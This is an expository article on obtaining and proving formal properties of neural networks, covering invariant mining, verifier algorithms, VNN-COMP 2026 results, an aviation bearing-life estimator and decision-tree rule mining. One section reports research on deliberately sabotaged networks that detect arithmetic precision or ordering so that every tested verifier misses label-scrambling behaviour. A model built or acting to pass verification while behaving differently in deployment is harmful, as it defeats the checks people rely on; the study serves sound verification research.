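# Deriving Formal Properties of Machine Learning Models from Training Data and Model Internals

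## What a formal property is and where it can come from

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system behaves in a certain way. It needs an exact description of the system and an exact statement to prove about it. For a trained neural network, the description is easy to get because the network is a formula with known numbers, but the statement is harder. Engineers usually take it from a requirement, a statement of what the system ought to do that people set before training or independently of it. Many networks have no requirement precise enough to prove, so researchers also look for statements in the training data and in the internal values of the trained network. A statement obtained this way is an *inferred property*.

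### A network as a function

A feed-forward network is a function F that takes a list of numbers x and returns another list, F(x). It is made up of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The usual choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" otherwise. A layer with weight matrix A and bias vector b computes ReLU(A·x + b), and F applies the layers in sequence, usually without a ReLU on the last one. Training finds the weights and biases.

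Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to check by hand, with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first term adds the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, if it does. So F returns the larger of its two inputs. Bollig then keeps the structure and puts in weights of the untidy kind that training produces:

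G(x₁, x₂) = 0.07 + 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

G(3, 2) = 3.049, G(4, 9) = 9.026, and G(4, 93) = 92.79, so G also seems to compute the maximum, at least approximately. It isn't obvious from the weights whether this is true. Many inferred properties begin as guesses like this.

### Preconditions, postconditions and three sources

A *formal property* is a statement about a model in exact mathematical form, which someone can prove or refute. Most properties of networks have the shape

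for all x: Pre(x) implies Post(F(x)).

Pre is the *precondition*, a condition on the input or on the values of internal neurons. Post is the *postcondition*, the condition the output should satisfy when the precondition holds. An input that satisfies the precondition and violates the postcondition is a *counterexample*, and a single one refutes the property. A model's *specification* is the set of properties people check it against.

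A network might set the power of a home heating system from the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the hour of the day. Before training, the manufacturer may require that the heating be off whenever the room is warmer than 25 °C. This property comes from a requirement. A property can also come from the dataset. If the training records contain no hour in which it was above 18 °C outside and the heating ran at more than 10% of its power, then "if it is above 18 °C outside, the power is at most 10%" is a candidate property, although nobody asked for it. Finally, an engineer who logs the hidden neurons may notice that the power stays under 5% whenever neuron 12 is off. This candidate comes from the trained model, and the engineer may not know what neuron 12 responds to.

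All three rules fit the same template, and the same software can check them, but a failure means something different for each. If the 25 °C rule fails, the network is wrong. If the 18 °C rule fails, the network may have learned badly, or the rule may have been a coincidence in the records. If the neuron 12 rule fails, the engineer has misread the network, which may still be good. A proof of the neuron 12 rule establishes that the network behaves that way, but not whether it should. Establishing that requires traceability, meaning documented links from each requirement to what implements and tests it.

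Requirements would be the better source if they were always available. They are available for heating control, where the inputs are named quantities, but mostly not for camera images. A carmaker can require that a car brake for pedestrians, but the network receives a list of pixel values, 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Nobody can write a formula over those values that is true exactly when the picture shows a pedestrian, because the pedestrian may be near or far, half behind a van, in a wheelchair or under an umbrella. Bollig makes the same point using dogs and cats, and adds that with such a formula "we probably would not need a neural network anymore."

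Participants in a 2019 US National Science Foundation workshop came to a similar view. Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) listed specifications that are "inherently difficult to pin down" among the features that set deep learning apart from ordinary software in the workshop's report, *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*. They called defining properties at the level of the model a necessary next step for verification.

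Some properties do not require a formal definition of "pedestrian". Local robustness, for example, requires that small changes to an image leave its label unchanged. Another such property is that a credit score does not depend on the applicant's sex. These properties are worth proving, but they are weak. A network that gives every image the same label, for instance, is perfectly robust.

### Likely invariants in ordinary programs

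Programmers faced a version of this problem long before neural networks were common. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) defines an invariant as a property that holds at a certain point or points in a program. Invariants help people who maintain the code, since a change should normally preserve them. Ernst and colleagues observe that programmers seldom write invariants down, and their tool, Daikon, infers them from the running program instead.

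The method, dynamic invariant detection, starts from templates: a variable is constant, is never zero, stays within a range, or is a linear function of another variable. Daikon runs the program on test inputs and records the values of variables at chosen points, such as a routine's entry and exit. It fills the templates with those variables to form candidate invariants and discards each candidate once a run violates it, which removes most false ones quickly. Candidates that no run violates are *likely* invariants.

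If a routine that withdraws money from an account is tested a hundred times, the candidate properties that hold in every run might include "new balance = old balance − amount", "new balance ≥ 0" and "amount ≤ 200". The first describes what the routine is for. The second is true if the code refuses overdrafts. The third holds only because no tester tried to withdraw more than 200. The record of the runs contains nothing that distinguishes the three.

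Properties that held on every observed run can then be checked by a tool that reasons about the code itself. In *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants*, Nimmer and Ernst (2001) combined Daikon with ESC/Java, which checks Java code without running it. Daikon's proposed properties might fail on a run that nobody had tried, but ESC/Java could check them for all runs. Daikon in turn helped with the work of choosing what to prove and annotating the program for ESC/Java, which Nimmer and Ernst describe as difficult and tedious.

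This division of labour carries over to neural networks almost unchanged. Researchers run the network on data, record inputs, neuron values and outputs, keep the candidate statements that no example violates, and pass them to a prover built for networks. Inputs and hidden neurons take the place of program variables, but hidden neurons have numbers instead of meaningful names. A person can judge at once whether a statement about the variable "balance" is sensible, because a programmer chose that name. A rule about neuron 12 may be true, and even proved, while its meaning for the world outside the network remains unknown. Explainability methods can help by linking an internal value to something people can name.

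### Three grades of evidence

A *likely property* is a statement that no example has violated. The strength of the evidence for it depends first on its *support*, the number or share of examples that satisfy the precondition. A rule about frost has barely been tested if the data include only two frosty days.

A rule with large support can still fail more often than one might expect. Suppose an engineer tolerates an error of 0.75 and conjectures that G stays within 0.75 of the true maximum for all pairs of inputs between 0 and 10. The engineer draws 1,000 random pairs and finds no exception. If a rule fails on a share p of all inputs, the chance that 1,000 independent samples show no failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.3% this is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the test excludes only failure rates above roughly 0.3% at 95% confidence. This bound is inversely proportional to the number of samples,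 so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million samples.

The conjecture about G is false. At the point (10, 0), the second hidden neuron is off, and G returns 10.853 where the maximum is 10. The violations fill a thin triangle in one corner of the square, covering about 0.07% of the square's area. A sample of 1,000 random points misses this triangle about half the time.

It helps to keep three grades of evidence apart:

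- *Observed on examples.* No recorded case violates the statement. Daikon's output has this grade, and so does the remark that G looks like a maximum.
- *Holding with a stated probability.* The statement fails on at most a certain share of inputs, with a certain confidence. This presupposes that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. It gives no protection against an input that somebody picks on purpose.
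- *Proved.* The statement holds for every input in a stated region, thin triangles included.

The grades are easy to confuse because tools of different grades can give the same answer, as they do in VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an entrant, SobolBox, that samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Two of them counted as wrong, both on a set of image-generating networks where the winner found twelve counterexamples and SobolBox found ten. Another entrant, NNV, has an optional method based on conformal prediction, which uses sampled runs to bound where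 a new output will probably fall. This method scales better to large networks, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

### What a verifier does

A *verifier* takes a network, a precondition and a postcondition, and tries to prove the property or find a counterexample. If it does neither within the time limit, it returns "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the standard definitions, by which a verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true.

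G is small enough to show how the most successful verifiers work. Let the property be that G never exceeds 11 for inputs between 0 and 10. The verifier first pushes the input ranges through the network. The first neuron can reach at most 5.3, the second 11.3 and the third 10.3, which gives an upper bound of 20.825 on the output. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The second neuron is large only when x₂ is large, and the third only when x₁ is large and x₂ is small, but the calculation allows for both being large at once.

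The verifier then splits the problem into cases according to whether a neuron is on or off. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, G is an ordinary linear formula whose maximum is easy to read off. The first neuron is never off in this square, so it needs no split. Apart from the single point (0, 0), three cases remain:

- third neuron off: G = 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂, at most 10.042
- second and third neurons on: G = 0.07 + 0.9943x₁ − 0.0019x₂, at most 10.013
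- second neuron off, third on: G = 0.07 + 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂, at most 10.853

All three lie below 11, which proves the property. We can also use these cases to repair the conjecture that failed, by adding the precondition that the third neuron is off. The first formula then puts G within 0.07 of the maximum throughout the square. A condition on one neuron is the simplest kind of activation pattern, and this one also has a meaning that a person can state, because the neuron is off exactly when x₁ ≤ x₂.

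Verifiers differ mainly in how tight their initial bounds are and how they choose the splits. The number of cases can double with each neuron whose state the bounds leave undetermined, so a network with 300 such neurons could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good bounds determine the state of most neurons, so the verifier doesn't have to split on them.

Researchers exchange problems in a common language, VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes its new version, the first to let a query refer to hidden layers. This matters for properties inferred from neurons because a precondition such as "the third neuron is off" can now go directly into a standard query.

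### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Each problem at VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026 the winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple entrant that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds, but never splits into cases, settled 1,551, so a fair part of the competition is no longer hard.

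The winner's results on six of the 24 sets of problems give an idea of the range:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Residual image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
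| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

Network size alone appears to be a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove. All the properties of the largest network in the table have been proved, but more than a third remain open for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. The size of the input region and the number of neurons that can switch within it matter more. One set of problems in the competition uses networks rewritten to compute the same function with more neurons in an undecided state, which makes the same property harder to prove.

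The transformers are also toy models by current standards, with two or three layers and about 60% accuracy on clean test images. The properties allow each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these problems. That result deserves some suspicion, because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere and few false proofs would be detected on this set. Its creators had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples.

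The sentence classifiers are the most instructive example of inferred properties because their preconditions come from data. The sentences come from two collections, one of questions about whether a chatbot is human and one of medical queries. They were reworded without changing their meaning, and a language model turned each rewording into 30 numbers. The precondition is the smallest box around the results, and the property is that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The property failed for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, or 61%. A failure does not necessarily mean that the classifier mislabels a real sentence, because a box also contains points that correspond to no sentence. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model that produces its inputs.

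A tool's answer of "proved" is also reliable only if the tool is correct. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they accept a claimed proof unless another entrant produces a valid counterexample. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or came without a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. One longer-term goal that Ladner and colleagues name is proofs that a separate program can check.

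### Real numbers and the program that runs

A proof normally concerns the function F on real numbers, but computers evaluate F in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, hold that any property a formal method establishes must be true of the program's actual executions. They note that some tools meet this requirement only for an idealised program that uses real numbers instead of floating-point ones, and that such tools must state this limitation.

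The difference can be large in principle. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because rounding removes the 1, while in double precision it gives 1. The order of operations also matters. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used such errors to find cases where two verifiers were unsound.

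Szász and colleagues also showed that a verifier can miss what the deployed network does even if it handles its own rounding correctly and so reliably bounds the real-number output. They built neurons that detect the precision or the order of the arithmetic by computing sums like those above, then wired these detectors into a classifier of handwritten digits so that one outcome scrambles the labels. One such network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another went from 0.11% to 98.11% on a graphics processor only because it received ten images at a time instead of one. All eight verifiers in the test missed the precision detector, and all missed the subtlest order detector, although that one never fired in any of the eight computing environments tested.

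These networks were sabotaged. In an ordinary trained network, rounding usually changes the output very little, and it can invalidate a proof only where the output is close to the limit in the postcondition. An engineer can allow for this by proving a stricter property, for instance that the correct label's score exceeds every other score by more than the largest rounding error the device can produce, but this requires knowledge of the device. Szász and colleagues expect any verifier that is sound in practice to need such knowledge too. If the device always adds in one known order, and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding, bounds from interval arithmetic hold for the running program. Many devices, especially graphics processors, do not add in a fixed order.

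Standards have begun to address the problem. VNN-LIB 2.0 requires query authors to declare the network's number type. VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 because its earlier tolerance for rounding allowed a proof and a counterexample for the same property to both count as correct. A counterexample must now satisfy the precondition exactly. It overturns another tool's proof only if the network violates the postcondition, with no tolerance, when run in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues concede that results for cases very close to the limit may still differ in another environment.

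## Properties built around data points in a bearing-life estimator

Aircraft contain many mechanical bearings, which wear out at different rates. Operators can replace them on a fixed schedule, or estimate each bearing's *remaining useful life* from sensor readings and replace it when the estimate is low. Collins Aerospace, a supplier of aircraft systems, trained neural networks to make this estimate. Its engineers take the general form of the properties they check from requirements, but they build most of the individual properties around points in a dataset.

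Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used the estimator as the test case in a joint project, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), and published their report in April 2023. According to EASA, the estimates are for maintenance on the ground. VNN-COMP has included the networks since 2022. The benchmark description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce adds a possible use in flight, where the estimate would show pilots a component's condition.

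### The estimator

The benchmark contains three networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. Collins trained all three on the same recordings of components that degrade during flight. Each input is a window of readings from a set of sensors at several successive time steps. A window contains 400 to 800 numbers; twenty signals over twenty time steps, for instance, make 400. Convolutional layers apply the same small group of weights at each position in the window, fully connected layers combine the results, and the network outputs one number, the predicted life.

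Each input to the estimator has a physical meaning, so engineers can write sensible statements about it, which they can't do for a pixel. But they have no formula for the right answer, because a bearing's life depends on its load, lubrication and defects too small to see. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, therefore formalise two weaker properties, stability and monotonicity, which they call "non-functional requirements". Both concern how the estimate changes when the inputs change, and do not guarantee that it is correct.

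### Two local properties

Stability, which the competition calls *local robustness*, means that a bounded change in some inputs causes only a bounded change in the output. Sensor readings contain noise, accidental or deliberate, and Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, give this as a reason to verify networks that predict remaining life or the charge left in a battery. Let x⁰ be a recorded window, S the set of inputs that may vary, δ the size of the variation relative to the recorded value, and ε the change in output that engineers tolerate. The property is then:

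for all x: if |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ δ·|x⁰ᵢ| for every i in S, and xᵢ = x⁰ᵢ for every other i, then |F(x) − F(x⁰)| ≤ ε.

*Monotonicity* means that worse wear must not lengthen the predicted life. Suppose the inputs in S are positive and rise as the bearing wears. Around the same window, the property is:

for all x: if x⁰ᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ (1 + δ)·x⁰ᵢ for every i in S, and xᵢ = x⁰ᵢ for every other i, then F(x) ≤ F(x⁰).

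A script generates the benchmark's properties around points it picks at random from the test data. For robustness, δ ranges from 5% to 40% and between 2 and 16 inputs vary. For monotonicity, the shifts range from 5% to 20%. Collins also supplies a few "if-then" properties that don't depend on a single recorded window. They set ranges for the inputs and require the predicted life to fall in an expected range.

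A miniature estimator with two inputs is enough to work through both local properties. Let u and v be wear indicators between 0 and 1, and let the predicted life in hours be

F(u, v) = 200 − 100·ReLU(u) − 60·ReLU(v − 0.5) + 150·ReLU(u − 0.7)

At the recorded point (0.5, 0.6), F predicts 144 hours. Suppose both inputs can vary by 10% and the tolerated change in the estimate is 10 hours. Then u lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and v between 0.54 and 0.66. Throughout this box, the neurons for u and v − 0.5 are on and the neuron for u − 0.7 is off, so F = 230 − 100u − 60v. F therefore ranges from 135.4 to 152.6 hours in the box. The estimate moves by at most 8.6 hours, which is within the 10-hour tolerance and proves the property.

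With a variation of 40%, u can reach 0.7 and v can reach 0.84. At those values the estimate is 109.6 hours, 34.4 below the starting value, so the property fails. Whether this is a fault depends on what causes the variation. If it is sensor noise, the estimate is too sensitive. If the bearing is really vibrating 40% more, a shorter estimate is correct, and the engineers would be wrong to demand stability. The number of inputs that vary helps to distinguish these cases. A 40% rise in two of 400 readings looks like a sensor glitch, while the same rise in all recent readings looks like wear.

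Engineers can also look for the largest variation that the network tolerates. In the miniature, the estimate falls by 0.86 hours for each per cent of variation, so the fall reaches the 10-hour limit at about 11.6%. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), at the technology company Thales and the KTH institute in Stockholm, use the verifier Marabou to measure robustness in this way for networks that detect faults in satellites. Engineers can compare the result with the known noise of a sensor, so it is often more useful than a yes or no answer for a variation chosen in advance.

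The miniature also violates monotonicity. At (0.68, 0.6) it predicts 126 hours. If u rises by 20%, to 0.816, the prediction becomes 129.8 hours, so a more worn bearing gets a longer predicted life. But the property holds for the same 20% shift starting from (0.65, 0.6). The prediction starts at 129 hours, falls to 124 at u = 0.70 and climbs back to 128 at u = 0.78, without ever exceeding 129. This rise with wear does not violate the local property, because the property compares each point only with the centre.

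Checking full monotonicity would mean comparing every pair of windows, which requires a query that runs the same network twice. Ladner and colleagues note that the older version of the VNN-LIB query language could not express such a query. The bearing properties are written in both the older and newer versions, so they must compare the output with a fixed number.

### What comes from data and what from engineers

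| Part of the property | Where it comes from | In the miniature |
|---|---|---|
| Centre point | Test data | (0.5, 0.6) |
| Range of each varying input | Recorded value and a percentage | 0.45 to 0.55 for u |
| Reference output | Trained network | 144 hours |
| Tolerated change in output | Engineering judgement | 10 hours |
| Direction of monotonicity | Knowledge of how bearings wear | Higher u, shorter life |

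The percentage can be chosen to suit a benchmark or derived from data. A benchmark needs problems that range from easy to hard, and a series from 5% to 40% provides them. For a real estimator, the percentage would naturally come from measurements of how much each sensor's readings scatter while the bearing's condition stays the same. The tolerated output change cannot be derived from the sensor recordings, because the error in hours that a maintenance planner can accept depends on inspection intervals, spare parts and the consequences of a failure, none of which the recordings contain.

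The robustness property uses the model's own estimate, F(x⁰), as its reference output, so it can hold even when that estimate is wrong. For example, if the bearing recorded at (0.5, 0.6) had failed after 60 hours, the property would still hold with an estimate of 144 hours. An engineer could replace F(x⁰) with the true life from the records. The property would then require the estimate to be accurate at that point as well as stable around it.

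Engineering knowledge is a more reliable source than data for the direction of monotonicity, though data might suggest it. If a faulty sensor gave low readings on a few badly worn bearings, a rule mined from those records could get the direction wrong, whereas an engineer knows that wear doesn't reverse. The same knowledge is a reason to doubt some counterexamples. A window in which a single reading jumps by 20% and the next one drops back may not describe any possible bearing, in which case a wrong estimate matters less.

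ForMuLA started from requirements. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2023) describes its properties as mathematical versions of requirements on the estimator. EASA likewise lists stability, robustness and "intended behaviours" as the things that formal methods can assess, in connection with its certification objectives. By the definitions used here, the general form of each property therefore comes from requirements and is not inferred. The engineers use data to turn that form into particular statements that a verifier can check.

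This makes the quality of the data part of the argument. If the test set contains no bearing that ran short of lubricant, no property will be centred on one, and verifying every property will not reveal the omission. EASA lists data quality among the things the project demonstrated on the estimator using formal methods and supporting statistical techniques. In the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Collins engineer Cofer (2023) assigns the data check in ForMuLA to statistical methods and the checks of stability, robustness and monotonicity to formal ones. That division seems right, because a proof about a network takes the data points as given and so cannot establish that the dataset covers the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions for the system's use.

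EASA does not recommend a particular tool and says that the methods still need to scale to larger models. The project's results contributed to a further research project, MLEAP, for which EASA lists three aviation applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, collision avoidance for drones, and visual inspection for maintenance.

### How the tools did

The 2026 competition had 62 problems on the bearing networks, made from 41 specifications. Seven of the thirteen tools settled all 62, proving 45 properties and refuting 17. Because these seven tools agreed on every problem, an error in any one tool is less of a concern here than on harder sets of problems.

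Two weaker results show that, for these networks, a good search was enough to find the failures, and a verifier was needed to prove the properties that held. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, found all 17 counterexamples but reported only one of the 45 true properties as true. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich that computes a region enclosing all possible outputs, proved all 45 and found no counterexamples. Kirov and colleagues had already combined proof and search in their own study. They first computed bounds by abstract interpretation, which passes whole ranges of inputs through the network, and then searched by simulation for inputs that break the property.

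The complete scores are probably due partly to the small size of the regions. A robustness property in this set lets at most 16 inputs vary and fixes at least 384 others at their recorded values, which leaves most neurons little room to switch. The scores are weaker evidence about a property that allows noise in every reading.

The 27% is the share of properties refuted, not the estimator's failure rate, although it looks high for aviation. The competition's totals combine the three kinds of property, and the variations go up to 40%. With variations that large, a counterexample to robustness may mean only that the tolerance was too strict. A counterexample to monotonicity is harder to dismiss because monotonicity involves no tolerance, but an engineer would still want to know how many hours the estimate gained and whether the window could occur.

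### Labelled data as a specification

If a verifier proved such a property around every point in the dataset, one might hope that together these properties would specify the whole network. Kirov and colleagues similarly replace *global* properties, which cover all inputs, with what they call a representative set of local ones at the test data points. They leave for future work both evidence that this replacement is sound and a bound on the error it introduces.

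Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, give the general idea a name, "data as specification", and argue that it fails. They study image classifiers, where each property comes from a labelled image. If x is an image with label i, the property is:

for all x′: if |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j, then the network's score for label i is higher than its score for any other label.

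Unlike the bearing property, this one takes its label from the data, so it requires the right answer as well as a stable one. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and ε limits this distance.

Their example comes from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. One test image shows a 1, and the nearest training image, also a 1, is 0.5294 away. An *adversarial example*, an image altered so that the network mislabels it, is only 0.2 from that training image, and the network classifies it as an 8. The property can therefore hold only in a neighbourhood of radius below 0.2 around the training image, which is far too small to include the test image. All other training images are at least as far from the test image, so their neighbourhoods would also need a radius of at least 0.5294 to reach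 it.

A single image isn't enough to show this for a whole dataset, since another training image might have an unusually large safe neighbourhood. Geng and colleagues therefore also compared images that share a label. For every digit, even the two closest images were much more than 0.05 apart, the largest variation in the 2021 competition's MNIST problems. By their count, neighbourhoods of training images cover 0% of the test images. They propose using a pattern of active and inactive neurons instead, which covers up to 84% of a digit's test images.

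Part of the gap comes from the distance measure. A digit moved sideways by one pixel looks the same to a person, but a pixel at the edge of the stroke may go from black to nearly white, which makes the distance close to 1. A measure that ignored small shifts would bring test and training images closer together, but it would also define neighbourhoods that are much harder to describe to a verifier. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of "similar" for images.

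A property can also be wrong because the data point it is built around is mislabeled. Geng and colleagues show a test image that the dataset labels 7 but that looks like a 1. A property built around that image would require the network to classify every similar image as a 7, and a verifier might prove that the network does so.

The distance argument is even stronger for the bearing estimator, because its robustness properties fix all but 2 to 16 of the inputs at the exact values of one recorded window. A window from another flight will differ slightly in almost every reading, so practically no new window falls inside the regions these properties cover, however many recorded windows the engineers use. The if-then properties are an exception because they allow ranges of inputs that are not tied to one recording.

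### Stability and correctness on new inputs

This is not a fair criticism of the engineers at Collins if they never meant the local properties to cover new inputs. Cofer distinguishes three questions about a trained network. *Generalisation* concerns inputs within the operational design domain but between the training points. *Stability* concerns small disturbances around the training points. *Robustness* concerns inputs near the edge of the domain, though the competition uses the word differently. A local property concerns stability. If a maintenance engineer wants to know whether a noisy reading could change an estimate by a hundred hours, it doesn't matter that tomorrow's window lies outside the region.

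This reply seems right. Geng and colleagues show that a set of local proofs can't define correct behaviour, but the definition of stability doesn't require it to. The reply also limits what Collins can conclude. The property covers only the estimator's stability around the recorded windows. In service the estimator will receive other windows, and the engineers need it to be stable around those too. Whether its stability extends to them is again a question of generalisation.

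Cofer lists several ways to gather evidence about how a network behaves between data points. One is to use the network's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each input, to find an upper bound on the output between training points. Another is to test the whole domain at high resolution, if the system is simple. That won't work for the bearing networks, since even two values for each of 400 inputs would give 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations.

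Statistics can provide some assurance about windows that were not checked. Suppose engineers draw 300 windows at random and a verifier proves the same stability property around each one. By the same reasoning as for the random tests of G, the engineers could then state with 95% confidence that the estimator is stable around at least 99% of the windows it will receive. The property is proved within each checked region, but the 99% bound is only statistical.

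The bound holds only if the windows are independent and resemble those in service, and recordings of bearings may not meet either condition. Successive windows from one bearing are nearly identical, so 300 windows from six bearings are closer to six independent observations than to 300. Drawing one window from each of many bearings would be safer, if the company has worn out that many.

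## Rules mined from data and older algorithms for neural networks in computer systems

Some neural networks that help run computer systems, such as those that choose the picture quality of a video stream or the rate at which a computer sends data, have so few inputs that a rule can cover a whole range of situations. The stability properties of the bearing estimator, by contrast, cover almost no new inputs, because each property fixes nearly all of several hundred readings. Researchers have mined rules for the networks with few inputs from records of what happened and from the decisions of older programs that do the same job without a neural network.

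### Small networks and hand-written rules

A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of about four seconds and stores each chunk at several *bitrates*, or amounts of data per second of video. The player keeps a *buffer* of chunks it has downloaded but not yet shown, and the picture freezes if the buffer empties. Pensieve is a network that picks the next chunk's bitrate from six options between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second, using the buffer level, recent download times and a few other measurements. Another network, Aurora, raises or lowers a sender's data rate according to recent delays and losses, a task called congestion control. Both learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving numerical rewards, so their training data contained no correct answers.

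These networks are small. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, count 48 neurons in Aurora and 384 in Pensieve. They suggest this is because experts had already picked informative inputs, which left the networks less to extract. The small size puts the networks within reach of verifiers, and the chosen inputs let people write rules about quantities they understand. One of the team's rules for Pensieve is that if video chunks keep arriving faster than they play, the network must eventually stop choosing the worst quality. Checking this rule involves several decisions, each of which affects the next input, so their tool, whiRL, joins k copies of the network into one larger network and uses a verifier to search for a k-step run that breaks the rule.

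The rule is sensible but weak. Jin, Yan and colleagues (2024) point out in *AutoSpec* that a viewer whose connection stays fast would expect high quality, not just something above the worst. Hand-written rules may also miss the situations that matter in practice. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) checked the video streaming and congestion control rules from the 2023 verification competition against logs of established algorithms and found that no logged moment satisfied any of the rules' preconditions.

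### AutoSpec: rules from recorded outcomes

AutoSpec produces rules of the form

if aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every input i, then c ≤ F(x) ≤ d.

The main example is a neural network that predicts the throughput of a mobile base station (the amount of data it carries per unit of time) from the previous four measurements. The correct answer is the throughput recorded in the fifth measurement.

Jin and colleagues set aside a tenth of the records for scoring and fit a decision tree to the rest. Each split in the tree tests one input, such as whether the latest measurement is below 40, and sends the records down one of two branches. The fitting algorithm chooses each test to make the answers within each branch as alike as possible. The path from the top of the tree to a final branch, or leaf, sets limits on the inputs, so each leaf corresponds to a box in the input space, which becomes the precondition.

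The postcondition comes from the records in the leaf. If the network sorts inputs into classes, the rule gives the most common class. If it predicts a number, the rule allows anything within one standard deviation of the mean. Suppose the next throughputs in a leaf were 40, 42, 44 and 54. The mean is 45 and the standard deviation is 5.4, so the rule requires a prediction between 39.6 and 50.4. The fourth record violates this rule, even though the rule was derived partly from it. If the values in a leaf follow a normal distribution, about 32% of them fall outside the range. Daikon would have discarded such a candidate rule at the first violation.

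The scoring has to penalise two kinds of useless rule. One allows any output for any input, so every network satisfies it. The other kind encloses a single record and demands exactly the recorded output, so it is right about that record and covers nothing else. Jin and colleagues exclude the first kind with a limit on width: a numerical range may span at most a tenth of the range of outputs in the whole dataset, and a rule about classes must name exactly one. They then sort the held-out records into three groups:

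- A *true positive* falls inside a precondition and satisfies the postcondition. If several rules cover it, it must satisfy them all.
- A *false positive* falls inside a precondition and violates a postcondition.
- A *false negative* falls inside no precondition.

*Precision* is TP/(TP + FP), the share of covered records that obey the rules, and measures accuracy. *Recall* is TP/(TP + FN) and measures coverage. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). All three scores compare the rules with records, not with the network that someone wants to verify.

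For a comparison by hand, an expert wrote rules for the throughput task on two principles: a steady rise or fall continues, and a stable value stays stable. With throughput divided into ten levels from 0 to 9, one rule is that 0, 2, 4, 6 leads to 8. The expert could not write any rules for the two larger tasks, which were detecting network intrusions from 78 inputs and identifying a radio beam from 4,096. Jin and colleagues also tried cutting the input space into a regular grid and grouping nearby records into clusters. They later revised the work, with a new split of the data, a depth limit for the tree and a looser limit on output ranges, and the throughput results changed considerably:

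| Source of rules | Precision | Recall | F1 | Revised precision | Revised F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90.7% | 44.7% | 59.9% | 89.6% | 54.2% |
| Grid | 78.6% | 99.5% | 87.9% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| Clusters | 72.8% | 99.7% | 84.1% | 69.6% | 82.1% |
| Decision tree (AutoSpec) | 98.5% | 100% | 99.2% | 71.9% | 83.6% |

The mined rules beat the expert's on F1 in both versions, but in the revised one only because of their higher coverage. When an expert's rule applied, it was right nine times in ten, compared with seven in ten for the tree's rules. Precision matters more to someone who wants to block a network's deployment over a broken rule. The tree also no longer beat the simple grid, though it still did far better than clustering on the two larger tasks, where the grid method ran out of time.

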